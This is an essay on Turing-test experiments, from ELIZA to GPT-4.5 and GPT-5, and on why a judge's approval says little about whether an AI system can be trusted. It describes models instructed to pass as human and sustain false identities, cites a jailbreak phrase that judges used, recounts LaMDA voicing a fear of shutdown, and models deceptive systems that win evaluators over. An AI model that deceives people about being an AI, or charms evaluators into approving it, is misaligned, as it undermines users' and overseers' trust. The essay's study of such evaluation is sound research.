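People have held typed conversations with computer programs since the 1960s. For about fifty years, the programs that did best with judges gave them very little to examine. Large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next words in enormous collections of text, can talk about almost anything. In several recent experiments, judges could not tell them from people.

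### From ELIZA to Eugene Goostman

ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychotherapist, had no knowledge of the world. The program split the user's sentence around its most important keyword and put the pieces into a template, swapping "I" for "you". When a user wrote that ELIZA seemed to hate them, it replied with a question about what made them think so. When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase, such as an invitation to go on. Weizenbaum chose the role of a therapist because a therapist can ask about the obvious without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

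At the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, the organisers confined each conversation to one topic and told the judges not to use "trickery or guile". The winning program, PC Therapist, had whimsical conversation as its topic, where a reply that ignores the question can pass for wit. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a human participant who answered questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much about the subject to seem human.

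The computer scientist Stuart Shieber criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Turing's game is demanding because the judge may raise any subject and press as hard as they like, and the organisers had removed both freedoms. Shieber also thought the prize was far too early. He compared it to a prize for human flight offered centuries before anyone could build an aeroplane. A jumper with good springs might have won such a prize without teaching anyone how to fly. The organisers reserved a grand prize for a program that passed robustly. According to *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (2023), they never awarded it, and the competition ended in 2020.

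The most famous claim of a pass before language models came from the University of Reading, which organised a test at the Royal Society in London in June 2014. After five-minute conversations, 10 of the 30 judges, or 33 per cent, took a program called Eugene Goostman for a human. Its programmers had given it the persona of a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine whose second language was English, so judges could excuse wrong answers and odd sentences. The university counted the result as a pass because it exceeded the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast, but two thirds of the judges had identified the machine.

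### Two conversations on one screen

Language models did better in two-party tests almost immediately. On the website humanornot.com, members of the public chatted briefly with a person or a language model. *Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* reports that they guessed correctly in 60 per cent of the conversations with a machine and 73 per cent of those with a person. In a later experiment, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time and its successor GPT-4o 77 per cent of the time, when both models had instructions to play a particular character. But a judge who talks to only one partner may assume that most partners are human, which would raise the machine's score.

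In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) removed this problem by showing each judge one human and one machine at once. They released the experiment as a preprint in 2025 and added a longer study before the journal PNAS published it in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego, with an average age of 21, and 158 people with an average age of 39 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

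Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human player. The judge had a split screen with a conversation on each side and could write to both partners for up to five minutes, in messages of at most 300 characters. The judge then chose the partner they thought was human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The software delayed the machines' replies according to the length of the messages, so that instant answers would not reveal which partner was the machine. The two groups played 1,023 games in all, with a median of eight messages per game.

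The win rate is the share of games in which the judge chose the machine as the human, so random guessing would give 50 per cent. The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and a modern copy of ELIZA.

| Machine player | All games | Students | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona prompt | 56% | 45% | 65% |
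| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

A win rate near 50 per cent could also mean that the judges weren't trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out. Judges in both groups picked the human over ELIZA far more often than chance, so they were paying enough attention to notice a weak opponent. Both groups also picked GPT-4.5 with a persona over the human significantly more than 50 per cent of the time, which random guessing would not explain.

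Five minutes is short, so the researchers ran a third study in which 205 people from Prolific had to talk for the full fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place. The judges exchanged about 44 messages per game but did no better than in the five-minute games. GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 per cent, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human players was barely statistically significant, so the longer study is stronger evidence that judges couldn't identify the machine than that they preferred it to the humans.

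The persona prompt told the model to play a young, rather introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after trying five prompts and seven models. The prompts with and without a persona both told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. Both also supplied the rules, recent news and facts the human players would know, such as the students' class schedule. GPT-4.5 therefore gained 37 percentage points from instructions about what sort of person to be. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear humanlike but were less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

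A newer model seems to have managed this. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave ChatGPT 5.2 the description of the experiment that their human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human player's. The researchers ran the test in Finnish and expected the model to lose, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. Each judge sent written questions to one person and the model and saw both answers together. Judges could take as long as they liked, and the games lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

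After 36 games, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. The result was close to chance, which Segersven and Henttonen had agreed in advance to count as a pass. But with only 36 games, a split this even would still be fairly common if Finnish judges in general were right 60 per cent of the time. The result shows that the American findings are not peculiar to English, but it cannot show that Finnish judges are right only half the time.

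Judges did much better in two earlier three-party tests that Jones and Bergen mention, one of them reported in a paper co-written by Proudfoot. They identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. Better models probably explain part of the change. The persona prompt must explain part of it too, since without one, students picked the human over GPT-4.5 in almost three games out of four.

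### What the judges asked

Judges made small talk about the partner's day, job or other personal details in 61 per cent of the five-minute games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. In 19 per cent, they asked outright whether the partner was human. They tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent, although Turing's sample questions had been about poetry, arithmetic and chess.

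Judges were most often right when they used the rarest approaches. Some typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes or nonsense words. Others tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen could not say whether these messages exposed the machines or whether the judges who thought of them were better at telling humans from machines. Questions about the weather or distinctively human experiences were among the least useful. People have written a great deal about falling in love and feeling the wind on their faces, so a language model has plenty to imitate.

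When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typo or a casual phrase, followed by how smoothly the conversation went. Some said they could just tell. Judges were more accurate when they relied on how directly a partner dealt with questions, or on whether the partner didn't know something that any AI would know. A modern machine has to hide knowledge to pass as human, much as Turing's machine would have had to make arithmetic mistakes.

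The Finnish judges also looked at style, and it misled them. Segersven and Henttonen had judges give a provisional verdict after every question, and they scored each basis for a verdict from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). Verdicts based on language scored −0.35. Judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person, but the model wrote it too. Verdicts based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on the known limits and habits of language models scored 0.29, although the sample was too small to be confident of that advantage.

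Personal matters thus helped the Finnish judges somewhat, while questions about human experience were nearly useless in the American games. The two studies measured slightly different things, because one classified the questions and the other classified the grounds for the verdict. For example, a Finnish judge could ask about someone's childhood and then base the verdict on a missing comma.

Jones and Bergen concluded in their preprint that the test measures humanlikeness, and the PNAS version explains how a machine can score higher than humans. A judge compares each partner with the judge's own ideas of a person and an AI. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic or seemed too rude to be an AI. GPT-4.5 could win by matching the judge's idea of a person more closely than the real person did. Human players might have scored as well if they too had been told to act like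 an introverted 19-year-old. The standard also changes, because people who get used to slangy chatbots will stop treating slang as a human trait.

This explanation makes it harder to dismiss the charge that the machines won by tricks. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks alone cannot win, since a machine has to seem more human than at least half of the people it plays against. But if judges decide largely on style, a machine with the right style can beat a person who types carefully, whatever else either of them writes. The Finnish scores suggest that this happens. Even so, style would not have helped a machine that could not follow the conversation, and conversing fluently on any subject for fifteen minutes is far beyond what ELIZA or Goostman could do.

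In the UC San Diego article, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and adds that they seem to be very good at it. The experimenters asked the models to lie, so a high win rate shows that a model can keep up a false identity under questioning when instructed to, but not how often it would do so unasked.

### Speech and the imitation of a particular person

Ava could supposedly pass for human by voice alone, but real voice systems were some way from this in 2025. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 28 people in conversations of 20 to 60 seconds with nine systems that take in speech and answer in speech, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers often asked the system to play a role, such as a friend back from a holiday, and discarded recordings in which it admitted to being an AI. They then had 397 people listen to recordings online and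 say whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

The listeners made 2,968 judgements. They took the systems for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real people as human 87 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in Chinese. The systems stayed on the subject and remembered what the other speaker had said almost as well as people did. Listeners could recognise them by their voices, which had a regular rhythm and misplaced emphasis and lacked "um"s and audible breaths. Some of these faults are easier to fix than poor conversation would be. The result does not cover voice systems released since.

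These listeners could not ask questions, so in that respect the test was easier for the machines than Turing's game, but the machines still failed. Typed conversation hides the features in which they were weakest, as Turing intended, so an evaluator can infer little from a win in a typed test about whether the system would pass in a telephone call.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) made the typed test harder by asking whether a machine can pass for one particular person. The judge chats with someone they know and with an impersonator, then says which is which. The researchers built a system on ten years of one co-author's private messages and tested it on 20 of that co-author's friends and colleagues. In ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the co-author, and the judges chose the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, it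 competed with the real co-author, and the judges chose the co-author thirteen times.

Wellyanto and colleagues acknowledge that neither result differs reliably from chance. Their rules also disqualified players who asked personal questions unrelated to the set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. A friend who suspected an impostor would probably start with that kind of question. The study suggests that a machine can copy someone's manner well enough to confuse their friends, but the rules kept those friends from using their best evidence.

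### Clues that judges miss

When judges cannot tell a machine from a person, either the text contains no clues or the judges fail to use them. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by measuring both the texts and the judges. They collected written answers from people and GPT-4 to questions about short stories involving deception, irony or misunderstanding, and later repeated the study with GPT-5. Judges read a story with one human and one machine answer and had to pick either the human's or the machine's. Across both rounds, 3,824 people took part. There was no conversation, so judges could not ask follow-up questions.

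The researchers first trained a simple statistical model to tell AI answers from human ones by features such as length, typos, repetition and punctuation. It was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 93 per cent for GPT-5. GPT-4's answers were recognisable mainly because they were too long. GPT-5's were closer to human length, and the remaining clues were mostly their punctuation and lack of typos.

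Human judges did better than chance against both GPT-4 and the newer GPT-5, but they did worse against GPT-5, and most missed clues that were in the text. Zhao and colleagues measured this with d′ ("d-prime"), a score from signal detection theory that is zero when a judge cannot tell two things apart and rises as the judge improves. When people had to pick the human answer, their d′ fell from 1.10 against GPT-4 to 0.27 against GPT-5. For a judge with no other bias, 0.27 means being right roughly 55 to 58 per cent of the time.

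GPT-4.5's 73 per cent in the American games is further evidence of this. If the machine had been indistinguishable from the human players, judges would have chosen it about half the time. They would have been right in nearly three games out of four if they had picked the partner who seemed less human. Jones and Bergen recognise that the machine in one sense failed a test of indistinguishability, but point out that people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might regularly beat another. Either way, the judges noticed a difference between the partners and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

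Zhao and colleagues also used the models as judges. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer whether it was asked to find the machine or the human, so it did worse than chance when looking for the human. GPT-5 did much better than people, with a d′ of about 2 in both tasks, but the reasons it gave for its choices only partly matched the features that predicted them.

Researchers at Université Paris Cité got almost the opposite result. In *When machines judge humanness*, seven language models, including ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interviewed hidden participants, asking up to ten questions. The participants were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. Each model was tested with two prompts, a short instruction to act human and a detailed persona of a 21-year-old runner who plays jazz trumpet and may make typing errors. With seven judges, seven model participants and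 two prompts, there were 98 trials with a hidden machine. The judges caught the machine in three of them, according to the Russian business magazine Инк, which says the study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*.

All three had only the short instruction, and their overly neat, structured answers exposed them. The persona removed that clue and shortened the average answer to 39 words, compared with 38 for the human volunteers. Claude refused to pretend to be human until the researchers explained that it was part of a study. The model judges also mistook other models for humans more often than they correctly identified people as human, so a habit of always answering "human" doesn't fully explain their errors.

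Li and colleagues likewise found that nine ready-made AI models were unreliable judges of recorded speech, although a system they trained for the purpose did well. GPT-5 had an easier task than the Paris models because it saw a human answer and a machine answer side by side and knew there was one of each. It was also a newer model, and the answers it judged came from story questions, not from an interview in which the other side was trying to deceive the judge. Nobody can say which difference matters most until someone tests GPT-5 or a later model in the interview design. For now, asking another chatbot is not a reliable way to find out whether a stranger online is a machine.

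The studies also disagree about whether experience with AI helps. In the speech test, listeners who knew AI best were right 79 per cent of the time, and those who knew it least were right 64 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen found no consistent effect of knowledge about language models, frequency of chatbot use, age or education. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but no better at picking out the human's. The results may differ because experience teaches people a machine's usual habits, which a persona prompt is meant to suppress. Players in the American games could use that knowledge only if the prompt had left some of those habits in place.

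### Agreement with a suspected machine

Judges' guesses about who wrote something are also connected with whether they agree with it. Around 2000, philosophers proposed a "moral Turing test", in which the judge compares a machine's moral judgements with a person's. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues ran a version in 2024 with 299 American adults, who read explanations of why certain acts were wrong, some written by people and some by GPT-4. Participants did not know at first that a machine had written any of them, and they rated GPT-4's explanations as better on almost every measure, including how trustworthy the writer seemed. When they were then asked to identify the machine's explanations, they did better than chance. The researchers suspect that participants recognised GPT-4's explanations by their quality.

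In *The moral Turing test* (2024), Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri asked 230 people whether they agreed with responses to moral dilemmas and whether they thought a machine had written them. Participants agreed more with the language models' responses than with the human ones, but they agreed less with any response they believed came from a machine. Both findings can hold because participants often guessed the source wrongly, and so agreed with machine responses that they thought a human had written.

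Suspecting that a machine wrote a moral judgement may make people disagree with it, but people may also suspect a machine because they find the judgement cold or foolish. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly labelling the same texts "human" or "machine". The first study still shows that people can find an unidentified writer trustworthy after reading a few paragraphs of its moral reasoning, when they know nothing about how it behaves.

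### Judges who know that they face a machine

In all of these tests, the machine's success depends on hiding that it is a machine. But some of ELIZA's users knew it was a program. Weizenbaum recalled in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and must have known what it was. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations with ELIZA to study them, people accused him of planning to spy on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists believed that programs of this kind could one day treat patients.

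Weizenbaum was appalled, and wrote that short contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because it uses humanlike words is now called the ELIZA effect. "Delusional" seems too strong for the secretary, since a person may want to keep a diary private without believing that it understands her. Weizenbaum's 1966 paper had been more careful, warning that an illusion of understanding might lead people to think the program's judgement deserved to be believed.

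ELIZA's 23 per cent win rate in the American games is a poor measure of the ELIZA effect, because those judges were trying to tell a human from a machine. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew she was talking to a program and didn't have to give a verdict.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA, a language model Google had built for conversation, was sentient. He had started talking to it to check whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful language. When he and a colleague asked what it was afraid of, its reply described a fear of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Google reviewed his evidence and rejected his conclusion. It put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules after he took his case outside the company, and dismissed him in July.

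Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a program and understood how it worked better than most people, so his case meets even the strong version of the Garland test. The published transcript shows how much he contributed to the result. Early in the interview, he told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model trained to continue conversations fittingly would probably accept the premise, whether or not it had experiences. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had behaved like the robot she wanted.

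Lemoine's explanation fits either answer LaMDA could give. On his account, if LaMDA claims to be a person, it is one, and if it denies this, it is obliging the person who asked. Both answers therefore deserve little weight. His colleagues had access to the same system and disagreed with him, and he told the newspaper that he had formed his belief as a priest rather than as a scientist.

Few people go as far as Lemoine, but others share his view to some degree. In a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming, about two thirds of 300 Americans rated ChatGPT's capacity for experience above the bottom of the scale. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to non-human minds, found in 2023 that about one in five American adults believed some AI systems were already sentient. In 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 838 members of the American public and 582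 AI researchers for the probability that an AI with subjective experience existed. The median answer was 5 per cent among the public and 1 per cent among the researchers.

These figures are closer than they look. A person who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that ChatGPT has experiences might well choose a rating just above the bottom of Colombatto and Fleming's scale, and so be counted among the two thirds. The same person would say no if asked for a yes or no answer. Most people seem unwilling to rule out that chatbots have experiences, but far fewer think they do.

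Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often attributed more experience to it. Regular conversation may create the impression of a mind, as it apparently did for Lemoine, but people who already sense a mind in the program may use it more because they enjoy talking to it. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would have to question the same people before and after they started using a chatbot.

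## Why does winning over a judge not show that a system can be trusted?

In the American games, nearly three judges in four mistook GPT-4.5 for the human. A judge who vouches for a system's honesty is also relying on a conversation with a system that may be very good at making an impression. The judge's approval is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy systems win it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

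### What an approval is worth

Suppose, for example, that an evaluator has 1,000 systems and 800 of them are trustworthy. Before any test, the evaluator can be 80 per cent confident that a system picked at random is trustworthy. A judge then talks to each system and approves 720 of the trustworthy ones, or 90 per cent. The judge rejects the other 80, perhaps because they were dull or admitted that they didn't know something.

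If the 200 untrustworthy systems are clumsy deceivers, the judge might approve only 60 of them, or 30 per cent. Of the 780 approved systems, 720 are trustworthy, so approval raises the evaluator's confidence in a system from 80 to 92 per cent. If better deceivers win approval 85 per cent of the time, 170 of them get through, and approval raises confidence only to 81 per cent. If they win approval 95 per cent of the time, approval lowers it to 79 per cent.

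| Share of untrustworthy systems that win approval | Confidence after approval | Confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 92% | 36% |
| 85% | 81% | 73% |
| 95% | 79% | 89% |

In the last row, the evaluator should have more confidence in a system the judge rejected than in one the judge accepted. This could happen if honest systems lose marks for contradicting the judge or declining to answer, while deceptive systems avoid doing either.

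Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence with a likelihood ratio, the chance of seeing the evidence if a claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. For the clumsy deceivers, the ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The evaluator started with odds of 4 to 1 that a system was trustworthy, and multiplying by 3 gives 12 to 1, which is the 92 per cent in the table. For the two groups of better deceivers, the ratios are about 1.06 and 0.95, which barely change the odds because a ratio of 1 would not change them at all.

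The judge cannot work out this ratio from even a good conversation, because the ratio depends on how often untrustworthy systems win approval, which is unknown until someone tests it. An evaluator could include some systems trained to deceive and count how many the judges approve, much as a laboratory checks a medical test on patients already known to be ill.

### Ten judges instead of one

Adding judges works very well against clumsy deceivers but much less well against persuasive ones. With clumsy deceivers, each approval multiplies the odds by 3, so three approvals from independent judges would raise confidence from 80 to about 99 per cent. With deceivers who win approval 85 per cent of the time, ten independent judges who all approve would raise it only from 80 to about 88 per cent.

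Even that figure holds only if the judges make their mistakes independently, and a shared weakness, such as a liking for flattery, affects them all. If all ten judges always react identically, their verdicts contain no more information than one, and confidence stays at 81 per cent.

Unanimous approval can even be a bad sign. Suppose that 85 per cent of deceivers can charm every judge, while each judge independently rejects one trustworthy system in ten for some minor reason. A trustworthy system then has a 35 per cent chance of winning over all ten judges, while a deceiver has an 85 per cent chance. Unanimous approval therefore lowers confidence that the system is trustworthy from 80 to 62 per cent. Real judges would fall somewhere between these cases. A second judge is more useful if they are likely to make different mistakes from the first, or if they are given different information.

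### Talk that costs nothing

Economists have studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who has a stake in the listener's decision. They call conversation cheap talk when speaking has no direct consequences for the speaker and doesn't commit them to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't and sends a message about it. The receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. In the model, a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reports only a broad range in which the truth lies.

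Suppose a seller knows a product's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The buyer wants to estimate the score as accurately as possible, but the seller wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the buyer believed exact scores, the seller would add 10 to each, and the buyer would soon stop believing them. The buyer can still believe a cruder report, in which the seller says "low" for any score below 30 and "high" for any score above it. The buyer takes "low" to mean about 15, the middle of the lower range, and "high" to mean about 65. A seller whose product scores exactly 30 would like the buyer to think 40. Both 15 and 65 are 25 points from 40, so this seller gains nothing by switching. Sellers with worse products prefer to say "low" and those with better products prefer to say "high", so both reports are honest.

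This honesty disappears as the seller's interests move away from the buyer's. If the seller wants the estimate to be 25 points too high, the buyer can learn nothing from any report. According to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, the sender can reveal everything when both sides want the same thing, but when their interests are directly opposed, talk achieves no more than babbling, meaning messages unrelated to the truth.

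If a sentence reliably earned approval, a system that does whatever wins approval, deserved or not, would say it just as a trustworthy system might. A judge who realised this would stop giving the sentence any weight. This is why Ava's friendliness gave Caleb little evidence that he could trust her. The argument applies even if the system doesn't want anything, as long as training or instructions have shaped its answers towards approval.

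In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence explained how employers can judge an ability they cannot see. They may be able to learn it from a degree if able people find degrees easier to earn than less able people do. Suppose being thought able is worth 100 to an applicant, and the effort of earning a degree is a burden of 60 to an able person and 120 to a less able one. Only able people will get a degree, so employers can use it to identify them. If easier courses reduce the less able person's burden to 80, everyone will get a degree, and employers can no longer use it to tell who is able.

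An expensive signal doesn't show that a system can be trusted if it costs every developer the same. A developer can spend a fortune giving a system a warm voice and perfect manners, but doing the same for an untrustworthy system would cost no more. A promise to compensate users for every serious failure is a better signal, because it costs a developer far more if their system fails often. The promise has to be enforceable, or developers of unreliable systems could make it too and never pay.

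### Trust and trustworthiness

A judge's approval of a system is direct evidence of the judge's attitude towards it, but not of whether the system is trustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has complained that people confuse trust with trustworthiness in public discussion when they treat a loss of trust as the problem and more trust as the cure. In a 2013 talk she said that people should aim for more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy, and that they should look for competence, honesty and reliability. Her example of good evidence was the shop where she buys her socks, which she trusts because it has made itself vulnerable to her by taking socks back without asking questions. The policy is also a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a shop with bad socks could not afford it.

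Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trust from mere reliance. Someone who trusts relies on another's goodwill and can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk, but they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. By this standard, it may be a mistake to speak of trusting a machine at all, unless machines can have goodwill. An evaluator can leave that question open, because people need good grounds for relying on a machine either way.

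Baier also proposed a test of whether trust between people is morally sound. Roughly, the trust is sound if it would survive each side learning why the other relies on it. Applied to machines, the test separates someone who relies on a calculator because engineers have checked its answers, and who loses no confidence when reminded of that reason, from someone who relies on a chatbot's medical advice because it always agrees with them, and who might lose a good deal of confidence on realizing it.

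### How well people detect lies

A judge's trust is weak evidence that a speaker is honest, because people tell lies from truth only slightly better than they would by guessing. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. In a typical experiment, each judge saw 16 people speak for about 52 seconds each, and half of the statements were lies. On average the judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best group in any experiment reached 73 per cent, and Bond and DePaulo attributed such high scores mainly to chance.

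The judges believed 61 per cent of the truths and about 52 per cent of the lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.17. If a speaker was 80 per cent likely to be telling the truth, a typical judge's belief would raise that to 82 per cent. Judging one statement from a stranger is a much smaller task than judging whether an AI system can be trusted, but these results suggest that the 85 per cent deceiver in the invented example is plausible.

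Experience does not seem to make people much better at detecting lies. In 20 comparisons where professionals such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists assessed the same statements as ordinary participants, Bond and DePaulo found no sign that the professionals were more accurate. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception*, DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues (1997) found a correlation of only 0.04 between how sure people were and how often they were right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People tended to be more confident when they believed a speaker, whether or not the speaker was telling the truth.

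People misjudge honesty partly because they look for the wrong signs. Most liars have justified the lie to themselves and feel no torment, but people expect them to seem tormented, fidget and avoid eye contact. Honest people who fear they won't be believed may look guilty. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which analysed 153 samples of judgements, found that people strongly associate deception with seeming incompetent. A language model that writes fluently and never hesitates would benefit from this association, whether or not what it writes is true.

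Typing removes misleading body language, and judges did better with written transcripts than with silent video. But transcripts gave them no clear advantage over recordings with sound, so a typed conversation with a machine probably doesn't make lies easy to spot. Using a machine as the judge may not solve the problem either. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge people's honesty in 12 studies, and it was right at best 57.7 per cent of the time. That model is now old, and a newer one might do better.

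### Interviews that make predictions worse

A poor judge can do harm even when the evaluator has other evidence. In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) found that an interview can stop people from making good use of better evidence. They asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict other students' average grades for a semester. Each participant made one prediction using background information, including the student's previous grades, and a 20-minute interview in which the participant could choose the questions. Most participants then made a prediction for a second student from background information alone.

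Predictions made without an interview correlated at 0.61 with the actual grades, but those made after an interview correlated at only 0.31. Participants could have reached 0.65 by repeating only the student's previous average, which they had been told was the best single predictor. Dana and colleagues explain the result by dilution, in which people given a lot of irrelevant detail put less weight on the one fact that matters.

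In some of the interviews, the interviewee secretly stopped answering truthfully halfway through. From then on, they said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. "Do you like early mornings?" would get a yes, because E and M are both in the first half. The answers had nothing to do with the person, but no interview broke down. Interviewers who received these answers felt they had learned as much as the other interviewers did. ELIZA's users did something similar when they found a purpose in its stock replies.

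In a second experiment, 64 students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Afterwards they learned that half of the recordings contained random answers, and they guessed which kind they had seen. They were right 66 per cent of the time, but they judged 19 of the 32 random interviews genuine. This time the interviews did not make predictions worse, mainly because the predictions without an interview were already poor. The first experiment also used only seven sets of grades from five students, so how much interviews harm predictions is uncertain. The finding that interviewers feel informed by meaningless answers is firmer because it appeared in both experiments.

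Many people still value interviews after hearing about the problem. When Dana and colleagues explained the methods to another 169 students, 57 per cent said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview. An evaluator who has good test results runs the same risk after a pleasant half-hour chat with the system, because the chat may feel like more important evidence than the results.

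### What the judge already believed

Two judges can read the same conversation, agree on how strong the evidence is, and reach opposite verdicts. Suppose both assign the conversation a likelihood ratio of 3 in the system's favour. A judge who was 10 per cent confident in the system beforehand should now be 25 per cent confident, and will still reject it. A judge who began at 60 per cent should now be at about 82 per cent, but would have approved the system without any conversation. Their verdicts differ only because one judge started out more confident than the other.

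Judges can also disagree about how strong the evidence is. The Nautilus essay raised this difficulty about a consciousness test called the ACT. For a judge who thinks only a biological brain can be conscious, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 however well the machine talks. The ACT's designers would first keep the system from learning how people talk about consciousness. This makes it less likely that the system is merely repeating what people say, but it would not persuade that judge.

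An evaluator can at least find out how much of a verdict comes from the judge by asking the judge to record their confidence before and after the conversation and comparing the two.

### The case for conversation

Courts and employers have long relied on conversation, so they probably learn something from it. *Rethinking the Validity of Interviews for Employment Decision Making* (Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt, 2013) counts job interviews among the most widely used selection tools across industries and countries. American courts bar lie-detecting devices and tell jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand". This popularity is weaker evidence than it seems, because people like interviews even when the answers are random. Jurors also have much more to go on than a witness's manner. They see documents and hear other witnesses, the opposing lawyer can question the witness,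 and a witness who lies under oath risks prison.

A conversation is no longer cheap talk when there are penalties for lying or ways to check what is said. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end, the listener can verify every claim, so the speaker can keep quiet but cannot lie. Most real conversations fall between the two, and a judge can move one towards the verifiable end by asking about things that can be checked. The crew in *2001* learned more from the second computer on Earth than from anything HAL told them. Bond and DePaulo report that people outside the laboratory also usually discover lies from physical evidence or other people, often weeks later, and seldom from how the liar behaved at the time.

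Length can also help. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, proved that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message, even if only one side has anything to reveal. Their proof concerns what two rational players could agree on, not whether a liar would slip up. But making more claims also gives a liar more chances to slip up, because ten separate claims form 45 pairs that could contradict each other, and fifty form 1,225. A hostile questioner who returns to the same events from different directions makes a false story harder to maintain.

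This advantage may be smaller against a machine, which can reread the whole conversation before each reply. In the American games, judges did no better in fifteen minutes than in five, though few of them tried anything like a cross-examination. A questioner could also ask several copies of a system the same questions in separate conversations, as police do with suspects. The copies would have to invent details without seeing each other's answers, although a shared habit or instruction could still give them the same false story.

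Some questions are designed so that honest and dishonest speakers will answer them differently. *Assessing lying about opinions* (Vrij, 2026) studies a method in which an interviewer asks people for their opinion on an issue, then asks them to play devil's advocate and argue the other side. Someone who lied in the first answer gives their real view in the second. If people have more to say for what they believe, a liar's second answer should be more detailed than the first. The method would be harder to use on a language model, which can produce fluent arguments for either side of almost any issue.

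Interviewers can also become more accurate when they have less freedom in what they ask. Alonso and Moscoso (2017) found that raters judged candidates more accurately with structured behavioural interviews, which ask every candidate set questions about what they did in past situations, than with conventional ones. They also found that knowing something about a candidate beforehand made the ratings worse. A judge of an AI system could therefore ask fixed questions and score the answers without seeing any other results, and the evaluator could combine the scores with those results afterwards.

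Charm is not a reason to distrust a system either. Good doctors and quacks can both have a pleasant manner. If trustworthy and untrustworthy systems are equally charming, an evaluator who was 80 per cent confident in a system before noticing its charm should remain 80 per cent confident. An evaluator who marks down every likeable system makes the same kind of mistake as one who approves them all, and may end up favouring systems that have learned to be blunt.

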